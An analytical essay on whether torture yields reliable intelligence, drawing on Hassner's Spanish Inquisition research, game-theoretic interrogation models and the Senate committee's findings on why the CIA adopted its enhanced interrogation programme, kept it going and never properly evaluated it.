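The political scientist Ron Hassner studied the Spanish Inquisition because its torturers kept good records and were not ashamed of them. The Inquisition was a church court that pursued heretics, including Christians it suspected of secretly practising Judaism or Islam. His article *The Cost of Torture* (2020) draws on a manuscript of 1,046 cases from Toledo between 1575 and 1610 and on the investigation of a network of Jews in Mexico between 1596 and 1601. He developed the argument in a book, *Anatomy of Torture* (2022).

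The Toledo inquisitors tortured 123 of the 1,046 suspects. According to *The Spanish Inquisition and the Effectiveness of Torture* (2020), a blogger's summary of the article, 29% of those 123 confessed, or about 36 people. Of the suspects they did not torture, 42% confessed. Fewer than one in ten of the confessions therefore came from prisoners under torture. The lower rate doesn't mean that torture made people less likely to confess, because the inquisitors saved it for prisoners they thought were holding out.

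The inquisitors Hassner studied worked slowly. They interviewed neighbours, planted informers in cells and sometimes spent years building a case before they tortured anyone. They usually avoided specific questions and instead ordered the prisoner to tell the truth, without saying about what. They then compared the answer with their files.

In Mexico City in May 1596, officials stripped Pedro Rodríguez Saz, tied his arms with cord and tightened it. He insisted that the witnesses against him had lied. At the second turn of the cord he begged for mercy, and the torturer left the room. Saz then named six people who had kept a Jewish fast with him and said whose house they had met in. He added that he had gone home that night and eaten fish, chickpeas, eggs and fruit.

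Hassner compared statements made under torture with those of witnesses who had not been tortured, and found that they matched on collaborators, places, events and practices. He described the information as "often reliable" in the article's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Spanish Inquisition and the learning curve* (2020). He also noted that the inquisitors were sceptical of it. They used torture mostly to confirm what they already suspected, because they did not trust it to reveal anything new.

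On his publications page, *Intelligence and Interrogation*, Hassner goes further and writes that torture has at times forced people to reveal crucial and truthful information that they would not otherwise have given up. This is a claim of added value in the strong sense, and it is harder to support from these files than the claim about reliability. A file can show that Saz talked after the second turn of the cord, but not that he would otherwise have stayed silent for another year in a cell. Where his answer merely agreed with earlier testimony, it mainly made the court more confident in what it had already heard.

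Some historians have a much lower opinion of inquisitors. Soyer (2017) argued that they presumed guilt, asked leading questions and often believed in the conspiracies they were investigating. The rules let prisoners withdraw a confession after torture, but those who did could expect to be tortured again. More than forty defendants in Alicante and Valencia nevertheless retracted their confessions in 1539 and 1540, and the trials collapsed. In Madrid between 1628 and 1632, descendants of converted Jews confessed under torture that they had whipped a statue of Christ and that it had spoken to them. One woman told the inquisitors that she would say she had done it if they wanted, but that she had not.

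Hassner's answer to this kind of objection is that prisoners can't easily guess what inquisitors want to hear if the inquisitors conceal the charge and ask no leading questions. Hassner and Soyer may both be right about their own cases, since they describe different tribunals and decades. But in the Madrid case several people agreed about something that never happened, which shows a weakness in using agreement between witnesses as a test of truth. Matching statements are good evidence only if the witnesses could not have picked up the story from one another, from rumour or from the court. Saz knew that the Inquisition had arrested a member of his circle about seven years earlier, so he had some idea of what it was looking for. His account may well have been true, though, as the detail about the chickpeas doesn't sound like something the judges suggested.

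Even on Hassner's reading, the Inquisition is a poor model for an agency that needs answers quickly. He thinks a modern state could get similar results only if a huge bureaucracy tortured thousands of people, and the intelligence would at best corroborate what the state had from other sources. He advises opponents of torture to argue that it is evil and to stop insisting that it doesn't work. A review of his book, Everything Is Horrible's *Does Torture Work?*, disagrees with this advice. The reviewer argues that officials who believe torture could stop an attack will probably use it whatever the moral objections, so it matters that there is so little evidence for the quick torture they imagine.

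### Schiemann's game

Formal models can help explain why coercive questioning so rarely produces good information, by showing what each side would do if it acted sensibly on its beliefs. Schiemann built one on the assumptions of people who defend torture. His interrogator is pragmatic, meaning she wants information and would rather not torture anyone without a reason. But the detainee can't rule out that she is a sadist who will hurt him whatever he says.

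She is just as unsure about him. He may be cooperative, with information he will give up if he believes doing so will end the pain. He may be resistant and stay silent or lie regardless. Or he may be innocent and have nothing to give.

The kind of question matters too. An innocent person cannot answer an objective question, such as "where is the safe house?", but anybody can say yes to a leading question that suggests an address.

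In the model, the detainee decides whether to talk, and the interrogator then decides whether to torture him. The outcome depends on three beliefs: whether he trusts her to stop once he talks, whether she thinks a man who has talked is still hiding something, and whether she thinks a man who says nothing may be innocent. The combinations of these beliefs give eight outcomes.

| Type of question | What the detainee does | What the interrogator does |
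|---|---|---|
| Either | Tells all he knows | Believes him and does not torture him |
| Either | Holds something back | Wrongly thinks he has told all and does not torture him |
| Objective | Tells all he knows | Thinks he is hiding more and tortures him |
| Objective | Holds something back | Thinks he is hiding more and tortures him |
| Leading | Agrees with her suggestion | Cannot tell whether he knows anything, but is satisfied |
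| Leading | Agrees with her suggestion | Knows he is innocent, but is satisfied |
| Either | Gives no information | Thinks he is hiding something and tortures him |
| Either | Gives no information | Thinks he is probably innocent and does not torture him |

The interrogator gets everything the detainee knows in only two of the eight outcomes, and in one of those she tortures him anyway. Even the best outcome depends on her willingness to torture anyone who stays silent, including the innocent, because otherwise a cooperative detainee would have no reason to talk. Schiemann concludes that no torture programme can both produce information and spare innocent people. The interrogator also cannot easily keep the torture mild. She cannot change how much the detainee values his secret, so if he stays silent she can adjust only the pain.

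The argument about innocent people is the strongest part of the model because it assumes only that the threat makes people talk and that the interrogator cannot tell who is innocent. In practice, many of those facing torture may be innocent. Schiemann cites an estimate by the political scientist Darius Rejali that in the Battle of Algiers the French arrested at least 15 innocent people for every insurgent.

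Schiemann's argument that the information will be unreliable is weaker. Two outcomes out of eight does not mean a one-in-four chance, because nothing makes the eight equally likely. He also plots the three beliefs as the sides of a cube and shows that the outcomes with full information fill only a small part of it. But a region's volume equals its probability only if every combination of beliefs is equally common, and there is no reason to expect that. He also counts partial information as a failure, although an agency that got one correct address from a man who knew three would probably consider that a success.

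James Mitchell, a psychologist who helped design the CIA's techniques, would say that the game misdescribes them. By his account, Khalid Shaykh Mohammad did not give up information during waterboarding. It weakened his resistance, and he talked later to avoid a repeat. The Alisons replied that the prisoner still has to believe that the interrogators won't start again if he talks, and that he can still lie, or tell the truth to interrogators who don't believe him. They are right about the prisoner's incentives, though the delay might give his memory time to recover.

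### The commitment problem

In *Torture and the Commitment Problem* (2016), the economists Sandeep Baliga and Jeffrey Ely focus on the interrogator's threats and promises. An interrogator has to convince a prisoner that the torture will stop if he talks and continue if he doesn't. Both are hard to believe, even if the interrogator is not a sadist.

A prisoner who reveals something shows that he may know more, which gives the interrogator more reason to torture him. A prisoner who foresees this will keep quiet from the start. Silence also weakens the threat of further torture, because it makes it less likely that he knows anything. Suppose that half of all prisoners know something, and that each of those has an even chance of breaking in any round of torture. The chance that a prisoner knows anything falls from a half to a third after one silent round, a fifth after two and a ninth after three.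 If the interrogator has any reason to avoid torture, such as the time it takes, the risk or his conscience, it will eventually not be worth continuing, and a prisoner with a secret can try to hold out until then.

Baliga and Ely found that these two problems greatly reduce the value of torture and can make it worthless. Their result depends on an interrogator who learns from the prisoner's silence, prefers not to torture, all else equal, and cannot commit to a plan in advance. They assumed that she could verify whatever the prisoner revealed, so the result does not depend on false confessions. If she could not verify it, she would do even worse.

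An interrogator could keep the threat credible by never treating silence as a sign that a prisoner knows nothing, but she would then go on torturing people who had nothing to tell her. Glenn Carle, a former CIA officer who interrogated a prisoner in the programme, described something close to this in another comment published with Schiemann's article. The guidance he received was to treat an unanswered question as proof that the prisoner was withholding the answer, and therefore to increase the pressure. When Carle objected that the man often didn't know, his colleagues took the objection as proof that he had "fallen in love" with his detainee.

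## Why did the CIA start and continue a programme that its own officers doubted?

Glenn Carle and other CIA officers, including interrogators, analysts, doctors and the chief of interrogations, raised doubts about the programme while it was running. In 1989 the agency had told Congress that such methods would probably produce false answers. The order in which the agency made its decisions partly explains why it used them anyway.

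### The decision came first

O'Mara and Schiemann both argue that American officials decided to use coercion before anyone had investigated whether it worked. CIA records examined by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence support their claim.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 September 2001 | President George W. Bush authorises the CIA to capture and detain dangerous terrorists. His order does not mention interrogation. |
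| Early November 2001 | CIA headquarters says that interrogations must generally follow practices that American courts consider lawful. |
| 26 November 2001 | CIA lawyers circulate a draft on a "novel" legal defence for officers who torture people to save lives. |
| 7 February 2002 | Bush decides that the Geneva Conventions' rule on humane treatment does not cover al-Qaeda prisoners. |
| 28 March 2002 | Pakistani officials and the CIA capture Abu Zubaydah. The same day, CIA lawyers discuss how to interpret the law against torture. |
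| April 2002 | A contract psychologist joins the interrogation team. Headquarters picks the most coercive of three plans. |
| 18 June to 4 August 2002 | The CIA keeps Abu Zubaydah in isolation for 47 days and asks him nothing. |
| Early July 2002 | The psychologist proposes 12 techniques from a military training course. |
| 24 July to 1 August 2002 | The attorney general approves most of the techniques orally, and his department then does so in writing. |
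| 4 August 2002 | The CIA starts using them. |

The lawyers were working on a defence for torture four months before the CIA had a prisoner. The committee found no sign that the agency had used that time to do any significant research into effective interrogation, such as asking experienced military or police interrogators, or to review its own past use of coercion. The only research the committee recorded from that period was a report on an al-Qaeda manual that seemed to teach members how to resist questioning.

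In July 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, asked for evidence on whether the techniques would cause lasting harm. Someone who knew the training course told a CIA officer collecting material for Rice that a prisoner under harsh treatment "may say anything to avoid further pain". The officer's notes did not go to the Justice Department.

The CIA left Abu Zubaydah unquestioned for 47 days, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that July that countless Americans might die unless he talked. The interrogation team had proposed the isolation partly to keep him off balance and partly because its members needed a break. Officials at headquarters may have thought that ordinary questions were useless by then and that they had to wait for permission to use harsher methods. But if the CIA had really expected him to reveal the next attack, it would presumably have kept questioning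 him.

In April 2008, after the CIA's last prisoner had given it no intelligence, an internal review eventually suggested doing the missing research, by surveying the methods that other American agencies and other countries used. The CIA held no prisoners by the end of that month.

### From training course to "science"

The techniques came from Survival, Evasion, Resistance and Escape (SERE), a course that exposes American troops, under controlled conditions, to treatment they might suffer if captured by an enemy that ignored the Geneva Conventions. James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen (Swigert and Dunbar in the Senate study), two psychologists who had worked at the Air Force's SERE school, brought the techniques to the CIA. Neither had ever interrogated a real prisoner or had special knowledge of al-Qaeda.

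Mitchell had reviewed research on "learned helplessness". In the 1960s, psychologists had given dogs inescapable electric shocks, and many of the dogs later did not try to avoid shocks they could easily have escaped. People may also become passive and depressed when they cannot control bad things that happen to them. Mitchell theorised that a prisoner in this state would cooperate and give information. The idea shaped the first plans for Abu Zubaydah, which included a white cell lit day and night, constant noise and broken sleep. A CIA lesson plan for new interrogators was titled "A Scientific Approach to Successful Interrogation".

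The research on learned helplessness was real, but it doesn't support using helplessness to make detainees talk. A detainee who has learned that nothing he does makes a difference has no reason to tell the truth. In Schiemann's model, the cooperative detainee talks because he believes talking will end the pain, and helplessness would destroy that belief.

The SERE course was also an odd source for a method of getting accurate answers. A senior CIA interrogator told the agency's inspector general in 2003 that Mitchell and Jessen's model derived from North Vietnamese torture of American airmen. The North Vietnamese had wanted confessions for propaganda, and most of the airmen knew little of military value. The interrogator thought the CIA needed a different model, because it was not seeking confessions.

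The course also did not show that the techniques were safe. In July 2002 the CIA officer in charge of the site where Abu Zubaydah was held reminded headquarters that the trainees were volunteers, and said nobody could promise the same result for a man who believed he would be treated this way for the rest of his life. Mitchell and Jessen had no direct experience of waterboarding, which the Air Force course did not use, but they called it an "absolutely convincing technique". The CIA's lawyers told the Justice Department that experts with extensive experience of interrogation methods were helping the agency.

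In 2013 the CIA defended hiring Mitchell and Jessen. It said that specialists in traditional interrogation did not meet its needs, and that it would have been derelict not to hire the two men once it was clear that the agency was heading into unknown territory. This defence makes sense only if the CIA had already decided to go beyond traditional interrogation, and according to the committee, Mitchell and Jessen had helped persuade it to do so.

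Mitchell and Jessen then judged the results by a standard that their method could hardly fail. On 9 August 2002, the sixth day of the techniques, the interrogation team reported that Abu Zubaydah probably had no new information about threats. Headquarters told the team to carry on, and the most aggressive phase lasted until 23 August. He never gave the information that the CIA had said the techniques were needed to get. But a cable apparently written by Mitchell and Jessen called the operation a success because it had confirmed that he was hiding nothing. They would surely have called it a success if he had revealed a plot, too. The cable recommended the operation as a template for other prisoners.

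### Fear, authority and money

The fear of another attack was genuine. A week after the September 11 attacks, someone began posting anthrax to news organisations and senators. Dianne Feinstein, a severe critic of the programme, wrote in her foreword to the Senate study that she had expected more attacks, and that politicians and the public had encouraged the CIA to do whatever it could. Fear may have led headquarters to overestimate what its prisoners knew. It wrongly thought that Abu Zubaydah knew about the next attack, and later made the same mistake about Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri and Ramzi bin al-Shibh.

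Fear explains why officials wanted a stronger method, but not why they thought this one was stronger or why the CIA was still using it in November 2007.

According to a December 2014 opinion piece in Common Dreams, the CIA ran the programme out of bureaucratic ambition. In this account, senior officers measure the agency's power by its "authorities", meaning what the law and the president allow it to do. George Tenet wrote in his memoirs that the CIA would get as many authorities as it had ever had. The programme also put the agency at the centre of the most important story of the time. The best evidence comes from 2005, when the deputy head of the CIA's Counterterrorism Center told a colleague that the agency had to "get out and sell" its story to the press, or Congress would cut its authorities and mess up its budget.

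This message shows that he cared about authority and money, but not that he thought the programme was useless. Someone who believed in it would also have wanted to protect its budget. The CIA also did not always act as if it wanted to run prisons. In autumn 2001 it decided that an American military base was the best place for prisoners and wanted the armed forces to host them. In 2005 it tried to hand many of its prisoners to the Defense Department, which refused. Between those two dates, however, it rejected the base at Guantánamo Bay for Abu Zubaydah, partly because it might lose control of him to the military or the FBI. Ambition probably had more to do with how the CIA defended the programme than with why it began.

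The contractors had a clearer interest in continuing the programme. Mitchell and Jessen designed the techniques, used them on prisoners, assessed whether prisoners were fit to undergo more of them, and helped judge whether the programme worked. In 2005 they formed a company, and the CIA soon handed almost the whole operation over to it. In 2006 the company's main contract was worth more than $180 million if the CIA took up every option. The company had received $81 million by the time the CIA ended the contract in 2009. The CIA also agreed to cover the company's legal costs and has paid more than $1 million under that agreement.

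The large contract helps to explain why the techniques lasted. It came too late to explain why the CIA adopted them in 2002, although the two men were already working for the agency then. The CIA took in only one prisoner in 2006 and one in 2007. Yet it still had an interrogation unit in 2008, and contractors filled 85% of the jobs there. Most of the people best placed to say that the unit was no longer needed therefore depended on it for their income.

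### Critics with little power

In 2007 Jean Maria Arrigo and Ray Bennett argued that the people with real expertise in interrogation were too junior to stop the abuse. The CIA's programme largely fits this description. The FBI agents who first questioned Abu Zubaydah spoke Arabic and had interrogated members of al-Qaeda before. They objected to the CIA's plan in April 2002 and offered several compromises. By their account, the CIA team rejected all the compromises without discussion. One agent complained that the psychologists had acquired "tremendous influence".

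People at the site had equally little success in August. Some were in tears after a session on the 8th, and two or three seemed likely to ask for a transfer if the sessions continued. When the team warned that they were approaching the legal limit, Jose Rodriguez, the head of the Counterterrorism Center, told them to keep speculation about legality out of their cables and emails.

But even senior officers could not always stop the coercion. In January 2003 the chief of interrogations learned that Jessen had proposed more of it for al-Nashiri, whom earlier interrogators had found mostly truthful. The chief told colleagues that he wanted nothing more to do with the programme, which he called a train wreck waiting to happen. He also drafted a cable asking why al-Nashiri would keep cooperating if the CIA was going to use the techniques on him either way. The cable also objected to Jessen serving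 as both psychologist and interrogator, since the psychologist is supposed to restrain the interrogator. Apparently nobody sent it. Headquarters approved the new round of coercion. Twenty-one months after that round ended, Jessen and another interrogator concluded that al-Nashiri had provided "essentially no actionable information".

The committee found that managers regularly overrode such concerns and that some supervisors told officers not to put them in writing. This made the doubts easier to ignore, because later readers of the files would find fewer of them.

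### Mistakes that cost nothing

The CIA rarely punished anyone for going too far. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence counted 119 prisoners, of whom at least 26 did not meet the legal standard for detention. With one known exception, CIA records do not show that the agency held anyone responsible for these cases. In 2013 the CIA said the real number was far lower than 26, but admitted that it had often been too slow to release people. After a prisoner died at a CIA site in November 2002, apparently of cold, headquarters decided not to discipline an officer involved, because headquarters itself had been keen to get as much information as possible from the prisoner.

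There were some penalties. An officer who threatened al-Nashiri with a gun and a drill received a reprimand and a five-day suspension. After the officer had retired, a senior CIA official approved him in 2005 for work on a CIA contract.

The CIA stated its attitude most clearly in the case of Khalid al-Masri, a German citizen. The inspector general found that the agency had no justification for holding him as long as it did. In October 2007 the CIA told Congress that it would take no action against an officer involved. It explained that its director was more willing to accept mistakes that "over connect the dots" than those that "under connect them".

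Critics said the CIA had failed to "connect the dots" before September 11. The director had some reason to prefer wrongful arrests to missed plots, because a missed plot can kill thousands of people, while a wrongful arrest usually harms one person and his family. But if a method of connecting the dots finds no more plots than chance would, tolerating its errors imprisons more innocent people without preventing any attacks.

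### A model of unequal blame

A simple model shows how unequal blame can lead an official to adopt a tool that does nothing. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let q be the chance of an attack during her time in office. B0 is the blame she would face for an attack if she had turned the tool down, and B1 is the blame if she had adopted it. C is what adopting the tool costs her personally, for example in legal risk. She adopts it if

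q(B0 − B1) > C

Suppose q is 5%, B0 is 100, B1 is 40 and C is 1. The left side is 0.05 × 60, or 3, which is more than C, so she adopts the tool. The formula does not include the tool's accuracy. The tool protects her by letting her say that she did everything she could.

This version assumes that the tool has no effect on the chance of an attack. If it reduces that chance by a share e, the condition becomes

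q(B0 − (1 − e)B1) > C

| What the tool does to the chance of an attack | e | Left side | Her decision if C is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes it | 1 | 5 | Adopts |
| Halves it | 0.5 | 4 | Adopts |
| Nothing | 0 | 3 | Adopts |
| Raises it by half | −0.5 | 2 | Adopts |
| Doubles it | −1 | 1 | Indifferent |

She prefers a tool that works to a useless one, but she will adopt either. She will even adopt one that makes an attack somewhat more likely, for example by sending investigators after false leads.

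If discipline for errors raised C to 3.5, she would still adopt a tool that halved the chance of an attack, but she would reject one that did nothing. If people also blamed her for an attack as much with the tool as without it, B1 would equal B0, the left side would shrink to q × e × B0, and a useless tool would gain her nothing.

Some of the CIA's behaviour fits the model. Before the programme began, the agency tried to reduce its officers' legal risk, and in July 2002 a CIA lawyer drafted a request for the Justice Department to promise in advance not to prosecute them. The agency suspended the techniques in 2004 while it sought a new legal opinion, and again in 2005 and 2006 after Congress and the Supreme Court had raised the legal risk. It did not suspend them when its interrogators reported that a prisoner had nothing left to tell. Headquarters repeatedly wanted to continue when officers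 at the site wanted to stop, as with Abu Zubaydah, al-Nashiri and bin al-Shibh. The officers at the site had to watch the techniques being used, while officials at headquarters had more reason to expect blame for a missed attack.

In March 2002, when the CIA was considering whether to let a foreign service interrogate Abu Zubaydah, its al-Qaeda unit was already thinking about how to explain a failure. The unit argued in a cable that the CIA should take part directly because, even if it did no better, "the reasons for the lack of progress will be transparent and reportable" to superiors. The unit was discussing where to hold him rather than how to question him.

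None of this proves that blame drove the decision. An official who sincerely feared an attack and thought the techniques might prevent one could have done most of the same things.

### Rival explanations

The most serious rival explanation is that officials sincerely believed the methods worked. In *The Persistence of Torture*, d'Ambruoso (2016) studied American torture in the Philippines from 1899 to 1902, in the CIA up to the Vietnam War, and after 2001. He argues that the ban on torture can make torture look effective. Some officials think that people who break the rules have an advantage in a ruthless world, so they infer that a forbidden method must be powerful. The ban is also vague, since nobody can say how many hours of forced standing amount to torture. An official can therefore convince himself that a technique is harsh enough to work but mild enough to be legal.

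This is plausible, and it fills a gap in the explanation from fear by suggesting why frightened people would choose this particular method. We can distinguish belief from fear of blame by looking at how officials reacted to reports that the method was producing nothing. Someone who wants to stop attacks should care much more about such a report, and be keener to test it, than someone who wants to avoid blame. Headquarters mostly dismissed these reports, which counts against sincere belief, though not decisively, because analysts who were certain that Abu Zubaydah knew about an attack would have taken his denials as resistance. Rodriguez later said that the analysts had been wrong about him. Private messages in which senior officials admitted that the techniques didn't work, while defending them to others, would be much stronger evidence, but the published record contains plenty of doubt from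 officers in the field and little from senior officials.

The behaviour of individual officers provides some evidence that revenge was a motive. Interrogators used the techniques on bin al-Shibh when he failed to address them as "sir". In 2003 the CIA stripped at least six prisoners and chained them up naked, or used other techniques on them, before asking them any questions. The written plans for such interrogations typically did not specify what information the CIA wanted. This looks more like punishment than an attempt to get information, although the stated purpose was to weaken resistance before questioning. d'Ambruoso found that anger, revenge and racism mattered as much as intelligence in American torture in Vietnam. Revenge is less convincing as the motive of officials who spent that July getting legal opinions and who chose prisoners for what they might know.

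A wish to intimidate other terrorists explains little about the CIA's programme, because they would have had to hear about it and the CIA kept it secret. The agency hid its prisons even from some American ambassadors, and planned to keep Abu Zubaydah cut off from the world for the rest of his life. Rejali has argued that torture can be good at intimidating people, so this motive may matter a great deal in states that want their citizens to know what happens in the cells.

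Political demand is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Politicians wanted results, and in March 2008 Bush vetoed a bill that would have limited the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army's manual. But the CIA itself proposed the harsh methods. Bush's order of September 2001 did not mention interrogation, and the CIA went to the White House and the Justice Department for approval. In 2003, when the White House said publicly that American forces treated prisoners humanely, the CIA worried that it was losing support and asked for its interrogation policy to be reaffirmed. Records of a politician asking for harsh methods before the CIA proposed them would strengthen this explanation considerably.

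The last rival explanation is habit. According to d'Ambruoso, Rejali showed that democracies under scrutiny developed torture methods that leave no marks. Many of the "enhanced" techniques descend from American slavery or British military punishments, and survived in colonial wars, campaigns against insurgents and interrogation manuals. The CIA also handed down interrogation methods in its own manuals. Its 1963 manual, KUBARK, covered isolation, threats, pain and hypnosis. In 1978 John Hart, a retired officer who had investigated the CIA's treatment of a Soviet defector, called that case an abomination. Five years later another officer copied large parts of KUBARK into a manual for training interrogators in Latin America.

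Habit would predict that the CIA reached for its old manuals in 2002. Instead it went to two outsiders and a military course, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found no record that it had looked at its own history. The armed forces are an awkward case for the theory too. According to *The U.S. Department of Defense and Its Torture Program*, the Defense Department had procedures for humane treatment for more than six decades, and people inside it had to challenge those procedures after September 11 before abuse could become policy. (What soldiers did in Vietnam suggests that the written rules were not the only habit they had.)

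Officers can also carry old habits into a new programme without consulting any files. In the 1980s, an officer who trained interrogators in Latin America used methods there that led the CIA's inspector general to recommend a reprimand. The CIA made him its chief of interrogations in autumn 2002, and a few months later he called the programme a train wreck.

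## Why did neither the CIA nor its overseers establish whether the programme worked?

While the programme was running, three reviews considered whether the enhanced interrogation techniques worked. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found no sign that any of the reviewers had checked the CIA's success stories against the agency's own files. The check mostly involves comparing dates and sources, and the committee's staff later did it for twenty cases using only documents.

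### Three reviews and no test

The CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, finished the earliest of these reviews in May 2004. In 1989, as the CIA's head of congressional affairs, he had signed the letter telling the Senate that such techniques would probably produce false answers. But his office heard about the programme only in November 2002, after a prisoner had died and the CIA had held at least 22 people. He then received reports of unauthorised techniques and possible human rights violations, so much of his review dealt with how officers had behaved. Harwood's essay against torture, *Enjoining an American Nightmare*, reports that Helgerson could not determine whether the techniques worked. Helgerson recommended that the CIA study their effectiveness within 90 days.

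Senior officials disliked his draft. Scott Muller, the CIA's general counsel, called it "imbalanced and inaccurate". James Pavitt, the head of operations, wrote that it should have reached the "conclusion that our efforts have thwarted attacks and saved lives".

The CIA gave the study that Helgerson wanted to two senior officers from outside the Counterterrorism Center, which ran the programme. They had twelve questions to answer, including how effective each technique was. They listened to briefings by the center's staff, talked to three of its senior managers and read nine documents, including an article by Mitchell and Jessen, the psychologists who had designed the techniques. The committee found no record that the two officers had looked at the interrogation cables. The officers said they could not assess the techniques without violating federal policy on research on human subjects. They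 still called the programme a success, even though they thought that the CIA should stop running prisons and leave interrogation to experienced law enforcement officers.

In January 2005 Helgerson told the CIA's director, Porter Goss, that this was not the independent review he had asked for. The CIA then planned a "blue ribbon" commission, which it thought nationally known political figures should lead. It ended up with two people from outside the CIA, whom the published Senate study does not name.

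The two reviewers reported separately in September 2005. One called the programme a "great success", but wrote that he had relied heavily on the center's staff for his facts and that neither his background nor his expertise suited him to judge interrogation techniques. The other concluded that there was "no objective way to answer the question of efficacy", because nobody could know whether other methods would have produced the same intelligence. He added that people inside the CIA firmly believed other methods would not have. Of the four reviewers who worked on the two follow-up studies, he reached the most careful verdict, but he could still have found out whether the intelligence came before or after the coercion.

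### Would a test have been an experiment on prisoners?

The two CIA officers thought a real test would break the rules on human experimentation, and the CIA's medical office also worried that studying the results of interrogations would amount to such experimentation. The objection has some merit, because if the CIA had used the techniques on some prisoners and withheld them from others to compare the results, it would have been experimenting on people who could not refuse.

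Helgerson replied that he wanted the CIA to review what it had already done and draw conclusions about what was safe and effective, and that he had never wanted "guinea pig research on human beings". He wrote that the agency had got into trouble over interrogation for decades because "we do not document and learn from our experience". His answer seems good, because reading old cables does no further harm to a prisoner. It is also strange to hold that the CIA could use an untested technique on someone but not study whether it had worked.

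Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, also asked for an independent study. The CIA replied in a December 2004 memorandum, "There is no way to conduct such a study", and listed plots that it said the techniques had helped to disrupt. The committee could not tell whether Rice received the memorandum. Three months later, in notes for a meeting with her successor's office, the CIA called an independent study "much needed".

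In 2013 the CIA gave a longer list of obstacles to evaluating the programme. Prisoners differed in personality, commitment to their cause and the importance of what they were hiding, and interrogators differed in skill and preferred techniques. Isolating the effect of any one technique was hard because the CIA had designed the whole experience, from the moment of capture, to make prisoners give in. The agency was also short of analysts, and secrecy limited who could see the evidence. These are good reasons to doubt that a study could have shown what a prisoner would have said without coercion. But dates could still have been checked, and the CIA agreed that it should have tried harder to evaluate its methods.

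### What the CIA measured instead

The CIA often measured the programme by how much intelligence it produced. The outside reviewer who called it a great success mentioned the "high volume of useful intelligence". But when a prisoner retracted a claim, the CIA usually left the original report in circulation and issued a new or revised one, so a lie and its retraction could both add to the total. When Majid Khan, an al-Qaeda prisoner, described a threat that the CIA thought he had probably made up, it circulated the report anyway because it could not disprove it. Keeping such reports was sensible, since analysts wanted to see what prisoners chose to lie about, and the reports carried warnings that the prisoner might be withholding information or trying to influence the reader. But the practice makes the number of reports nearly useless as evidence that a method works.

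The CIA also collected examples of the programme's successes but not of its failures. In July 2003 the head of its al-Qaeda unit asked his officers for material to show senior managers, especially "reporting that helped reveal or stop plots". His deputy replied that information from prisoners had saved countless American lives and that the techniques had been the key to getting it. The unit also sent a more sober assessment of Khalid Shaykh Mohammad. According to this assessment, he had admitted only to plots inside the United States that had been abandoned or already disrupted. He had made things up to tell interrogators "what he thought they wanted to hear", and he generally gave information only when confronted with what they already knew.

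On 29 July the CIA's director, George Tenet, and Muller briefed Vice President Dick Cheney, Rice and the attorney general. They used the success stories and left out the sober assessment, so an overseer who heard only this briefing could not have known that the assessment existed.

A third mistake was to credit the techniques with everything a prisoner had said. In March 2005 the CIA told the Justice Department that Hassan Ghul had described al-Qaeda's refuge in the Shkai valley "after" it used the techniques on him. But at least 16 of the 21 reports he supplied before the CIA used the techniques contained information about Shkai. When the outside reviewer called "the program" a great success, he was similarly counting everything that prisoners had told the CIA, with or without coercion.

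The CIA later explained that its officers had judged the techniques by comparing how prisoners behaved before and after they were used. This is weak evidence, since a prisoner may start talking for other reasons. The officers also often had little earlier behaviour to compare, because the CIA usually began using the techniques as soon as a prisoner arrived.

Many of the people judging the programme also had a stake in it. The CIA's lucrative contract with Mitchell and Jessen's company required the two men to evaluate their own techniques, and in 2013 the CIA conceded that this was a conflict of interest. The conflict also affected reviewers who had no stake of their own, because they got most of their facts from the staff of the Counterterrorism Center and were independent only in how they interpreted them.

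The CIA's records would have made it hard for even a determined reviewer to establish whether the programme worked. More than half of the CIA's prisoners passed through a single site, which the committee called COBALT, and the CIA kept almost no detailed records of interrogations there in 2002. Records from sites in other countries became less detailed over time. A senior interrogator told Helgerson's office that officers argued by phone, and that the cables made everything look "all rosy". The CIA also had no complete list of its prisoners, which a reviewer would have needed to count how many people each method was used on and work out how often it succeeded. The CIA said that it had held fewer than 100 people, when the true number was at least 119.

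Videotapes would have been better evidence than the cables. The CIA had taped interrogations of Abu Zubaydah and Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, but it destroyed the tapes in 2005. According to the committee, a senator's proposal for an independent commission had prompted renewed calls inside the CIA to destroy them. Michael Hayden, a later director, assured the committee that the cables were "a more than adequate representation of the tapes". But the cables did not mention that Abu Zubaydah had once become "completely unresponsive" on the waterboard, with bubbles rising through his open mouth. The committee learned this from internal emails. The tapes might not have settled the matter, because 21 hours of recordings, including two waterboarding sessions, were already missing from the catalogue.

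### The CIA's admission

In finding 16 of its published study, the Senate committee criticised the lack of evaluation. The CIA agreed "in full" in 2013, when it responded to a version of the study in which this was Conclusion 10. It wrote that it needed to develop the "structure, expertise, and methodologies" to evaluate its covert actions more objectively and systematically, and called this the most important lesson it drew from the study.

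The CIA maintained that it had mostly been right about the value of the intelligence, and admitted only that it had never properly compared its interrogation techniques with other ways of getting it. In *The CIA's Torture Report Response*, Micah Zenko asked what the agency's claims of success had been based on if it could not evaluate the programme. He took the admission to mean that the CIA was also unable to evaluate its drone strikes, which he estimated had killed 3,500 people. His reading goes somewhat further than what the CIA had written.

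The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't justify the CIA's earlier claims that the techniques worked and that the intelligence was otherwise unavailable, because both claims are about the method. In 2013 the CIA said its officers sincerely believed they could not have got the information another way, but it called that belief "inherently speculative".

The CIA's own reviewers recommended in 2013 that a senior official take 90 days to propose a system for regular and rigorous assessments of covert action. They also said the assessors should be at arm's length from whoever ran the programme. In a fact sheet issued when the Senate study came out, the CIA (2014) reported several reforms as complete, including a rule that planners of sensitive programmes must consider leaks and an exit strategy from the start. It said that it "is improving" its assessments of effectiveness but gave no details.

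### When the overseers found out

An agency's overseers may test its methods even if the agency does not. Most of the CIA's overseers learned about the techniques only after the agency had begun using them.

| Overseer | When they learned about the techniques |
|---|---|
| Justice Department and national security adviser | By July 2002, before the CIA used them |
| Leaders of the Senate committee | September 2002 |
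| CIA inspector general | November 2002 |
| Secretaries of state and defence | September 2003 |
| President Bush | 2002 by his own account; April 2006 according to CIA records |
| The rest of the Senate committee | 6 September 2006 |

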